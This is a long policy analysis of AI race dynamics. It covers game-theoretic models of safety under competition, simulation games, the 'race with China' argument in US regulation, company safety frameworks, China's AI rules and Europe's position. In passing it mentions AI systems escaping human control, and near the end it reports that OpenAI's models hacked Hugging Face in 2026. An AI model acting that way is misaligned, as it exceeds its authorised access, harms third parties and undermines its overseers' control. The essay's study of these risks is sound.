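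Decisiveness can also change as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942 scientists were far more certain, and the American government had much more reason to hurry. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest using how confident scientists say they are as a rough measure of decisiveness. In 2023 they warned that hype about language models could make a race needlessly dangerous, and cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. Many developers now expect much faster progress, so by this measure the race has become more decisive.

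A further result is that both states take less care if the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster, because part of the benefit of each state's precautions goes to its rival. Another is that if one state minds a disaster less than the other, it cuts safety, and its more careful rival does too. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect autocracies to be less careful, by analogy with research on military casualties. The analogy is weak evidence about AI, because an autocrat has as much to lose as anyone from a system that escapes control.

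### When safer technology makes a race riskier

Better safety methods can lead to more risk-taking. Suppose a state can deploy a powerful system with a 25 percent chance of disaster, or a weaker one with a 5 percent chance, and chooses the weaker one. Researchers then cut the risk of the powerful system to 15 percent. If the state switches to the powerful system as a result, its risk of disaster rises from 5 to 15 percent.

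*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) calls this risk compensation. In its model, two states learn more about a technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A state that has completely mastered the technology can deploy it without risk, so both states have a reason to be patient.

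In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. Both states deploy their most capable versions if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard can hold back, and above 20 percent the leader can too. A safety improvement that lowered the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore lead both states to deploy their most capable versions. Once they are doing so, each further improvement makes the race safer. States reach that point sooner when enmity is high, so safety research is more likely to help in those races.

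This complicates the advice of Rendall and colleagues to share AI safety methods with rivals. Sharing a method reduces the danger if it makes a reckless rival's system safer, but may increase it if a cautious rival decides to deploy as a result. AI companies release most of their best models within months, which makes them more like states that are already deploying. The danger is greatest when a company is holding back a model and a new method makes it seem safe enough to release, even though much of the risk remains.

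The models also differ on how a gap between rivals affects safety. For Armstrong and colleagues, a larger gap between two known rivals always lets the leader act more safely. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford and colleagues found that a laggard that is not very capable will not use a risky technology unless it catches up, but a capable laggard facing a hated rival may gamble on a system it barely understands. They compare the laggard to a runner near the end of a race. A runner who is far behind gives up, and one who is level has a fair chance without cheating, but one who is slightly behind may cut a corner.

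Chip controls could therefore raise or lower safety. They raise it if they give the leader time and the leader uses it for safety, or if they leave China so far behind that it has no realistic chance of catching up, even by taking safety risks. They lower it if they make China more hostile but leave it capable enough to take those risks.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a game of trust

The models above assume a race and describe how much care the racers take. In a simpler kind of model, the countries choose whether to race at all. The table below illustrates this with invented payoffs, with country A's listed first in each cell. If either country races, p is the chance of a catastrophe that hurts both equally.

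| Illustration | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | −10 − 100p, 10 − 100p |
| **A races** | 10 − 100p, −10 − 100p | −100p, −100p |

If B races, A always does better by racing, because it avoids the 10 points it would lose by being beaten. If B restrains, A gets 4 by restraining and 10 − 100p by racing, so it prefers to race when p is below 6 percent. Below that level the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race although both would be better off if they both restrained.

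When p is above 6 percent, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone. Each country's choice therefore depends on how much it trusts the other. A does better to restrain itself if the chance that B will do the same is above 10/(4 + 100p). A needs to be at least 71 percent confident of B's restraint when p is 10 percent, but only 42 percent when p is 20 percent. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Greater danger makes restraint easier, but only if both governments recognise the danger.

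This result depends heavily on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. If B's project brought its own risk, so that both countries lost 200p when both raced, then once p passed 10 percent each country would do better to hold back whatever its rival did, and neither would need to trust the other.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), gives a general condition for which of the two games the countries are playing. The first country to build AGI gets A, the other gets B, and both lose c if either accelerates. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first. Accelerating alone therefore has an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than c, and a game of trust if it is smaller.

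Suppose being first is worth 100 (A), being second is worth 40 (B), and x is 0.3. The gain from accelerating alone is then (0.5 − 0.3) × 60, or 12. If accelerating has a cost of 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, but if the cost is 15, mutual restraint is stable. Restraint is also stable at a cost of 10 if accelerating helps less, so that x is 0.4 and the gain is only 6. Governments can therefore change the game by sharing the benefits of AGI, which brings A and B closer, or by convincing each other of the danger.

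#### Playing more than once

Countries can revise their decisions as AI improves, and in many repeated games players cooperate because they fear later retaliation. AGI makes cooperation harder because its arrival ends the game. Abraham and colleagues model a series of rounds, each with a probability p that AGI does not arrive (a different p from the one in the table above). Countries also earn something from ordinary AI in each round.

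If each country has to choose one course and keep to it, mutual restraint is stable when

(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

where C is what a country earns per round when both restrain, and F is what it earns by accelerating alone. With the payoffs above and a cost of 10, the term in square brackets is 2. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, restraint has to earn about 0.22 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn 2 more. Cooperation thus becomes harder as AGI comes closer.

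It is also doubtful that restraint would earn a country more, because a country that accelerates alone should normally sell better products, at least for a while. Cooperation is easier if each country threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does. If AGI is far enough away, this threat can sustain cooperation as long as both countries earn more from mutual restraint than from mutual racing. The threat works only if each country can detect when the other accelerates.

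Abraham and colleagues suggest that incentives will favour acceleration until countries can coordinate on the basis of a shared understanding of the risks. Their algebra does not establish this, because it gives either game depending on the size of c. They also assume that both countries assess the risks and rewards identically, which American and Chinese officials plainly don't. The newer RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), analyses a series of games and ends by adding risks that accumulate, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems. Root finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation to limit that spread.

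A bargain can also partly replace trust. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer if both sides gain more from keeping it than from breaking it. When the prize for being first is large, however, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between them.

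### Races played by people

Players in these models calculate correctly and have only a few options, whereas people in simulation games can invent their own moves. In *Intelligence Rising*, four teams usually play the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn represents two years. A team takes up to two political actions and divides its research effort among AI projects, and it can keep some decisions secret. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes with dice. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and a final dice roll usually helps decide whether it is safe.

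*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 included people who worked, or were training to work, in AI or AI governance.

The companies almost always raced when research was public. They told governments that safety was important, but put most of their effort into capability until the end. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team with the most advanced AI a chance to delay deployment, and no team did so because of an imminent safety concern. Players sometimes agreed to pause at an earlier stage, and those games often ended better. It may be much easier to stop before any team has an advanced AI ready to deploy.

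Players also did things that the mathematical models leave out. Teams stole each other's research so often that several could reach the most advanced AI in the same turn. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader. In about a third of the most recent games, a shortage of computing power was the main reason for China's moves against Taiwan. Agreements to slow down were rare, and at least one team with strong research usually broke them in secret. A lead that provokes theft or an attack gives the leader much less time for safety than d/e suggests.

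Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a good outcome often depends on a promise that the winner will leave other governments their independence. In the basic model, such a promise would lower e, because losing would no longer mean domination. But they could not say what would make a winner keep that promise.

The games are weak evidence about what real governments would do. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the moves and then wrote the paper. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, which partly explains why races were frequent. When a treaty existed, the facilitator could ask each team privately whether it wanted to cheat, which may have prompted some teams to cheat.

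The players were also unusual. All five conference games took place at gatherings of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, and most players came from Europe or the United States. They portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as America, which is the opposite of what Emery-Xu and colleagues expect from autocracies. This shows what Westerners interested in AI risk imagine about China, but little about China itself. The players' refusal to delay is more informative because they knew the dangers better than most people, although they were risking a bad score rather than their lives.

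### What the results depend on

Some of the assumptions that matter most are open to checking now. Others concern events that have never happened.

| Assumption | If it is false | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work costs a lot of time | Developers gain little by skipping it | Yes, from testing schedules and delayed releases |
| Enough care makes AI safe | A long lead does not remove the danger | Only for today's systems |
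| Rivals are close | The leader can afford more care | Yes for public models, poorly for unreleased ones |
| A rival's safe victory would be terrible | Nobody has much reason to cut safety | Surveys can measure the belief, but not whether it is right |
| The first to finish takes most of the prize | Racing brings little advantage | Not before someone has won |
| Each country acts as a single player | Competition inside a country may matter more | Yes |

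The most optimistic assumption is that enough care makes AI safe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the chance of disaster can be zero only because a team can choose complete safety. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, even a team with no rivals could lose control of it. Reducing competition would give researchers more time to find a method, but would not guarantee that they found one.

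The assumption that each country is a single player matters most for American policy. Several American companies are closer in capability to one another than to their Chinese competitors, and export controls do not widen the gaps between them. In the basic model, a leader that is 0.05 ahead of a rival, with enmity of 0.5 (e = 0.5), can maintain a safety level of 0.1. That is half the level it could maintain if the rival were 0.2 behind and enmity were at its full value (e = 1).

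## What the race argument has done to safety rules and company practice

In formal models, rivals take less care because they are afraid of losing. In politics, anyone who dislikes a safety rule can also appeal to that fear by saying the rule would help China win. So when a government drops a rule or a company rushes a release, companies may be competing with each other, a government may be responding to something a rival state has done, or someone may have persuaded officials that they are in a race, whether or not they are.

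The right remedy for weaker safety rules and practices depends on the cause. If OpenAI cuts its tests short to release a model before Google does, it would probably have done so even if China had no AI industry. Only a rule that binds both companies would help. If a president drops a rule because advisers tell him the country would lose its lead, better information about that lead might change his decision.

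### From Facebook to the AI Action Plan

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim trace the argument's history in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), and one of them retold much of it in Transformer. They argue that technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to seek looser regulation, military contracts and, in some cases, export controls. Transformer's main funder has also supported two institutions that, according to the article itself, helped shape the Biden administration's chip controls. But most of the statements the paper cites were public, so readers can check them.

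In April 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of Facebook users. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". He was asking for light regulation, since in the same answer he accepted that companies should get special consent before using facial recognition.

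In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, found the race argument in campaigns against a federal privacy law, antitrust bills in 2022 and an AI accountability bill. Companies had other objections to those bills, and most bills fail, so the argument's use in these campaigns is weak evidence that it worked.

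California's SB 1047 is a better-documented case. The 2024 bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks and keep a way to shut them down. It would also have exposed developers to lawsuits if they neglected precautions and a disaster followed. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

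Newsom did not mention China in his veto message. He objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models did harm. He may have had reasons he did not give. But a year later, while companies were still warning about China, he signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

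In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said DeepSeek's R1 showed that Trump had been right, because Biden had held American companies back without asking whether China would do the same. But R1 cannot have been the reason for the revocation, since DeepSeek released it that same day and the Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier.

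That March, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for what became America's AI Action Plan. It mentioned China in every one, and more than 30 times in all, according to Transformer. It wanted relief from state AI laws, faster construction of data centres and the right to train on copyrighted works. Otherwise, it wrote, "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI" (quoted in The Wire China).

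The administration's plan partly met the requests on state laws and data centres. On copyright, Trump said in July 2025 that AI companies should not have to pay to use articles and books, but in December he called for federal rules that would respect copyright (DLA Piper, 2025). This does not show that OpenAI changed the policy, because other companies made similar requests and the administration already favoured deregulation.

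### The fight over state laws

Companies and their allies in Washington have used the race argument most persistently against state AI laws. Their aim is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state ones. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri recalls that supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules warned that without it the United States would lose the race to China.

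| Date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI rules | The House passed it |
| July 2025 | A similar pause | The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Preemption in the annual defence bill | Supporters failed to get it included |
| December 2025 | An executive order against state AI laws | Trump signed it |
| June 2026 | A bipartisan House draft overriding state laws for three years | Congress had not passed it by early December |
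| September 2026 | A Senate draft overriding state laws, with new federal safety powers | Congress had not passed it by early December |

Trump's December 2025 order seeking to limit state regulation of AI followed months of lobbying led by OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous and set conditions on broadband money for states. "It is pass/fail versus China," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the signing. The order uses the same reasoning, stating that to win, American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Trump pushes back against states regulating AI with executive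 order* (2025).

An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can discourage states from passing one. On the day Trump signed his order, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, acted on the RAISE Act, a safety bill the state legislature had passed. DLA Piper suggested that her action might already be an effect of the order. Later that month she signed a version closer to California's law. But companies had been lobbying her for months, and she had publicly attacked a draft of the order, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the order influenced her.

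The 99–1 vote is hard to reconcile with what the China specialist Samm Sacks told Transformer about Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Republican governors, including Ron DeSantis of Florida, also opposed Trump's attempt to override the states. Since then, supporters of preemption have had to offer more in return. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would preempt state laws for three years instead of ten. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate negotiators' draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. If Congress passed something like it, it would be the strongest federal AI law so far, even though the campaign for preemption began as an effort to deregulate.

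### A telephone call about testing

The clearest case of the race argument affecting a safety measure is from May 2026. Trump was due to sign an order letting developers voluntarily show the government a frontier model before release, so that officials and selected companies could find and fix software flaws that the model might help attackers exploit. The drafters had specified that nothing in the section authorised compulsory licensing. The White House cancelled the signing about three hours before the ceremony. Trump told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

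*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, who had left his official post, telephoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that people in the industry feared voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American companies and give China the lead. Earlier that week, Sacks had indicated that he would not oppose the plan, according to Fortune (2026). Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation, but a source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) gave a simpler reason, that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, he might have cancelled the ceremony even without the argument about China.

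Twelve days later, Trump signed an order after all. The government can now examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to Fortune's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). Frazier and Rozenshtein had discussed a 90-day window in the earlier draft, so the objections may have shortened the testing period by about two months per model. Reporters could not immediately tell what else had changed.

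### Money in elections

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. A super PAC is a political fund that can spend without limit if it does not coordinate with candidates. The fund's stated aims include opposing policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". By June 2026 it had raised more than $100 million and entered nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Meta launched two funds of its own. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a rival fund that favours safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026).

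The two sides were closer in spending than in fundraising. By late June, groups favouring lighter rules had spent $22 million and groups favouring safety rules nearly $28 million, according to figures in Fortune (2026). Both sides fought over a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, lost. In November, most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, including the South Carolina candidate they had bet on most heavily, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. AI and cryptocurrency funds together spent $250 million, according to White (2026) in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't*. Most of the money they spent in competitive races went to candidates who lost.

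These election results don't show that voters rejected the race argument. Political funds often run advertisements about other subjects, and candidates lose for many reasons. A fund can also influence politicians it never targets, if fear of its advertisements makes them avoid a subject. Election results would show little of that effect.

### Is a safety rule a handicap?

Transformer concedes that some people who make the race argument believe it. The argument has not always helped the industry. The AI Now Institute calls it a "double-edged sword" because officials also used it to justify chip controls that Nvidia and Oracle opposed. People who want America to win also disagree about regulation. Days before Trump cancelled the May ceremony, the nationalist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies asked him to make testing compulsory.

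Officials have also applied the argument selectively. Washington has repeatedly loosened chip controls, which suggests to Rendall and colleagues that it has not consistently been racing. If a voluntary safety test endangers the American lead, it is hard to see how selling H200 chips to China does not.

Still, some rules do slow companies down, as the race argument claims. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the May order, accept that a company that joined would release its models later than one that did not. They doubt that the government has enough testers, since companies had recently released six models within three months. They also worry that officials could favour some companies through a secret benchmark and through their choice of which companies get early access.

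How much a government review slows AI companies depends largely on whether it holds up only a model's public release or also its use in research. Suppose a company builds four successive generations of models and the government reviews each for 90 days before release. If the company can use each model to build the next one during the review, customers get every model 90 days late. If the company must also wait 90 days before using a model for research, and has nothing else useful to do, customers get the fourth model 360 days late. The May order covered only public release, so it would have delayed companies much less than the compulsory waits that Dario Amodei proposed in November.

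Abiri rejects the belief that deregulation would make a country safer, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that even if rivalry is real, this belief depends on three mistaken assumptions: that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that rules seriously slow innovation, and that the security gained from a lead outweighs the danger of having fewer safeguards.

On whether leads last, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The gap has since stopped closing, but it is still small. A small lead can support either side of the argument, because it makes extra speed less valuable and any delay riskier.

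His argument that rules can help innovation is weaker. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped create the carmakers Tesla and BYD. He notes that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns the environment, and one review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. But carmakers plan over years, while AI companies replace their best models within months, so a fixed delay matters more to AI companies.

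Abiri's best argument is about security, because a lead over China would not protect Americans from a criminal using an American model. He expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier at first, then biological weapons, and finally to leave governments unable to control AGI. But this argument supports only rules that reduce these risks, since a paperwork requirement that stops no attacks still slows the company that must comply.

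Abiri's title describes each country deregulating because its rival might. Many American officials have reasoned that way, but China has kept adding rules.

### What China regulates

China introduced binding rules for recommendation algorithms in March 2022, for synthetic images and voices in January 2023, and for public chatbots in August 2023. Since September 2025, Chinese companies have also had to label content made by AI. That December, regulators proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human companions.

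The chatbot rules, known as the Interim Measures, affect language models most. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a company must register its algorithm and pass a security assessment. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

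Chinese officials weakened these rules before adopting them. The April 2023 draft required companies to ensure that their training data was accurate, which is close to impossible with text from the internet. The final version asked them to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempted research and internal use. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that officials also used the rules to promote Chinese algorithms, chips and computing power. Beijing was weighing control against growth, but it still adopted binding rules despite the competition.

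The rules cover very different dangers from California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026:

| | China's Interim Measures | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for the largest companies |
| Main concerns | Political content, false information, discrimination, privacy | Disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion |
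| Before release | Registration and a security assessment for influential services | A published safety plan and a report on the model |
| Models used only inside the company | Exempt | The largest developers must send the state summaries of their risk assessments |
| Can officials refuse permission? | In practice, yes | No |

A chatbot that criticises the Communist Party is therefore more likely to violate the Interim Measures than a laboratory model that could escape human control. China's national AI safety framework, updated in September 2025, discusses loss of control, but it is voluntary. A Chinese company can also publish a model's weights for users abroad without offering a service that the Interim Measures cover.

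Chinese companies have had to get approval for public chatbots since 2023 and have stayed within months of the frontier. This contradicts the simple claim that an American rule would hold companies back while their Chinese competitors worked without any. Nobody knows whether the Chinese companies would have been closer to the frontier without the rules. Their success also does not show that compulsory tests for catastrophic risks would do little to slow companies, because China has not required such tests.

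### Promises that depend on competitors

Since 2023 the leading developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Some companies reserved the right to weaken their safeguards if a competitor proved less careful. Anthropic wrote in its 2024 policy that it might do so if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because its own model would then add little risk. OpenAI introduced a similar clause in April 2025. It promised to announce any such change, to check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

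These clauses are reasonable for a company acting alone, but if every developer had one, the least careful developer could lower the standard for all of them. The assumption that a second dangerous model adds little risk is also doubtful. If two models can help someone make a biological weapon, an attacker who fails to get around the safeguards on one can try the other.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment from its original 2023 policy to unilaterally stop training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also wrote that American policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth, and that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone. It kept a narrower commitment to delay if it was leading the field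 and saw a significant risk of catastrophe, and promised to publish regular risk reports.

Anthropic's change is unusually direct evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment, because the company itself named competition as a reason. It also suggests how the race argument could affect companies without changing what they believe. If the argument helps to stop a law that would bind every developer, each must decide alone how much it can do for safety without falling behind. The change does not show that Anthropic has trained a more dangerous model than it otherwise would have, since it had never publicly halted training under the old promise.

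### Shorter tests and delayed releases

The evidence on testing comes mostly from insiders. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some people testing OpenAI's o3 had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the tests blamed pressure to keep up with competitors.

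OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o and said automation had made its later testing more efficient. Automation can make a short test as thorough as a long one, but some dangerous abilities appear only after people have spent weeks trying different prompts and tools. The competitors in these accounts were mainly American, so the accounts are evidence about competition between companies more than about rivalry with China.

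Companies have also delayed or withheld models. In 2022 Anthropic held back an early version of its chatbot Claude, partly to avoid speeding up competition, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years to run more safety tests, even though Chinese companies were gaining users with their own open-weight models. It released the model in August. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Mythos model so that they could fix security flaws before attackers could use such a model to find them.

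In September 2026 Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its own AI development before and would do so again. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that this undercuts the industry's usual claim that it cannot escape the race. Altman had an interest in appearing careful, but the delayed releases support his statement. They also show the limits of voluntary caution, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave up its place in the market. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model by weeks, and Anthropic could sell Mythos to some customers while withholding it from others.

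Accidents are poor evidence of racing unless somebody investigates the cause, because developers with no competitors can make mistakes too. Roytburg mentions that OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. To blame competition, an investigator would have to find that OpenAI had skipped or shortened a check because of a competitor, and that the check would have prevented the attack.

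### How strong the evidence of cause is

The evidence that competition between companies lowers safety is moderately strong. Developers added provisions about competitors to their safety policies. Anthropic cited competition as a reason for dropping a promise, and insiders cited it as a reason for shorter tests. This evidence does not measure how much the risk of a disaster rose.

The evidence that the race argument weakens government rules is good for a few decisions but poor for most. In May 2026, reporters established who called the president and what he said afterwards, although his dislike of regulation is also a plausible explanation for his decision. In most other cases, lobbyists used several arguments at once on politicians who may already have agreed with them. The race argument clearly failed in the Senate's 99–1 vote.

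Evidence that China's own actions had an effect is the hardest to find. Federal safety policy changed most sharply when Trump took office in January 2025, and he had promised that change well before DeepSeek's success. American officials may have feared China's progress for years, but that fear alone did not determine safety policy, since Biden introduced the testing requirements that Trump revoked.

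An experiment could separate the effect of the wording from these other influences. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran a similar one in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. They showed randomly chosen groups different messages about an AI arms race with China, then asked about military investment and cooperation with China. They did not ask about safety rules at home, so the survey does not measure how much such messages change support for those rules, which is the effect that matters to lobbyists.

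Polls suggest that the race argument would have to overcome strong public support for AI safety rules. In a 2025 Gallup survey of more than 3,000 American adults, 80 percent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, while 9 percent preferred speed even if it meant fewer rules. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group founded by Eric Schmidt that wants America to win the AI race. But people who accept slower development in principle might change their minds if told that China would overtake the United States.

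Researchers could cheaply test whether a warning about China changes public support for a law on safety testing. They could describe the law to 2,000 people and add the warning for a randomly chosen half. A difference in support of five percentage points or more would be unlikely to arise by chance. The experiment would measure the effect on voters, but not on the one person whom the call that stopped the May ceremony had to persuade.

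## Europe between the two powers

American politicians use the race argument to protect a lead. Because European officials think they are behind, they use it to justify loosening rules and spending public money. Some Europeans say the European Union (EU) has already lost the race.

### The case that Europe has lost

Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, made the best-known version of this case in a September 2024 report for the European Commission, the EU's executive. He found that only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European. American developers had built about 70 percent of the most important AI models since 2017. EU companies received 6 percent of the world's funding for AI start-ups, and American companies received 61 percent. Of 147 European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021, 40 had moved their headquarters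 abroad, mostly to the United States. Draghi estimated that Europe needed another €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year for energy and defence as well as technology.

Later figures show the same pattern. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. In December 2026, neither the best closed model nor the best open-weight model was European. Economists at the US Federal Reserve estimated in October 2025 that the EU had about 5 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power, compared with 74 percent for the United States and 14 percent for China. They relied on an incomplete list of large clusters, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

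On 30 November 2026 Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, presented a blueprint with ten proposed initiatives. He had planned to deliver it in March 2027 but hurried because AI was improving so fast. He warned that without immediate action Europe risked falling further behind in the global AI race (EUbusiness, *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth*, 2026). He said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026).

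That deadline is hard to reconcile with the blueprint's own goals, which are for 2030. One goal is for Europe to have 15 percent of the world's computing power. If Europe has 5 percent now and the world's total grows tenfold by 2030, Europe's capacity would have to grow thirtyfold. Chinese companies have also shown that a follower can stay within months of the frontier, so a country that misses a 2028 deadline would not necessarily be shut out. It might be shut out if AI begins to improve itself quickly, but the blueprint is mostly about using AI in industry, where Europe could start late and still gain.

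### What Europe has

Europe's strongest asset is ASML, the Dutch company that makes all the world's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Nvidia's best chips are made with these machines, so every American laboratory that uses those chips depends on ASML. ASML in turn depends on mirrors and lasers from Germany. It also needs American parts, including light sources from California, and this gives the US government a say over where ASML sells its machines.

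Europe also does good research, but often does not own the results. DeepMind has belonged to Google since 2014 and is based in London, which is no longer in the EU. The most prominent independent developer in the EU is Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023 by former DeepMind and Meta researchers. ASML became its largest shareholder in September 2025 by investing €1.3 billion. This was a large investment by European standards, but the four biggest American investors planned to spend about as much on AI every day in 2026.

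The EU's 450 million people are another advantage, because few companies want to give up so many customers. Snabe also cites industrial expertise and good data. He picked six sectors where AI could help Europe most: health, transport, food and farming, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. European officials believe the EU is "uniquely positioned to lead" in AI for robots and other machines, according to Bracy's *The EU's push to lead in AI robotics gains steam*. Snabe chairs Siemens, which sells factory automation, so he has a commercial interest in this strategy as well as experience of it.

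The strategy resembles China's AI+ policy, and both draw support from Jeffrey Ding's theory that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it. But by that theory, Europe benefits only if its businesses adopt AI quickly. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20 percent of companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier. The share was 42 percent in Denmark and 5 percent in Romania. European factories installed about 16 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, less than a third of China's share. A Chinese company has owned Kuka, one of Germany's leading robot makers, since 2017.

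### From the AI Act to the Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a product-safety law, not as a way to win a race. The proposal would ban a few practices outright and set stricter rules for riskier uses. "High-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or helps run a power grid, would need risk controls, good data, records and human oversight. After ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers added duties for developers of general-purpose models. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, must normally test it for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

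The EU almost dropped those duties for fear of falling behind. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the underlying models and proposed that developers regulate themselves. Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha had lobbied against the rules. Negotiators agreed on binding rules anyway in December, and President Emmanuel Macron then complained that "we will regulate things that we will no longer produce or invent". The law took effect in August 2024, but most of its duties were due to start later.

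In February 2025, US Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He warned Europeans that excessive regulation could kill the industry. At the same summit, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the race was far from over and announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres called gigafactories. In its work programme, adopted that day, the Commission dropped a proposed law that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI.

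The Commission must have prepared both decisions before Vance spoke, so his speech was probably not the cause. The Commission said it dropped the liability law because it saw no prospect of agreement on it, and its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, denied that American pressure was the reason. Draghi's report is a more likely influence on the spending, since it had set the Commission's economic agenda five months earlier.

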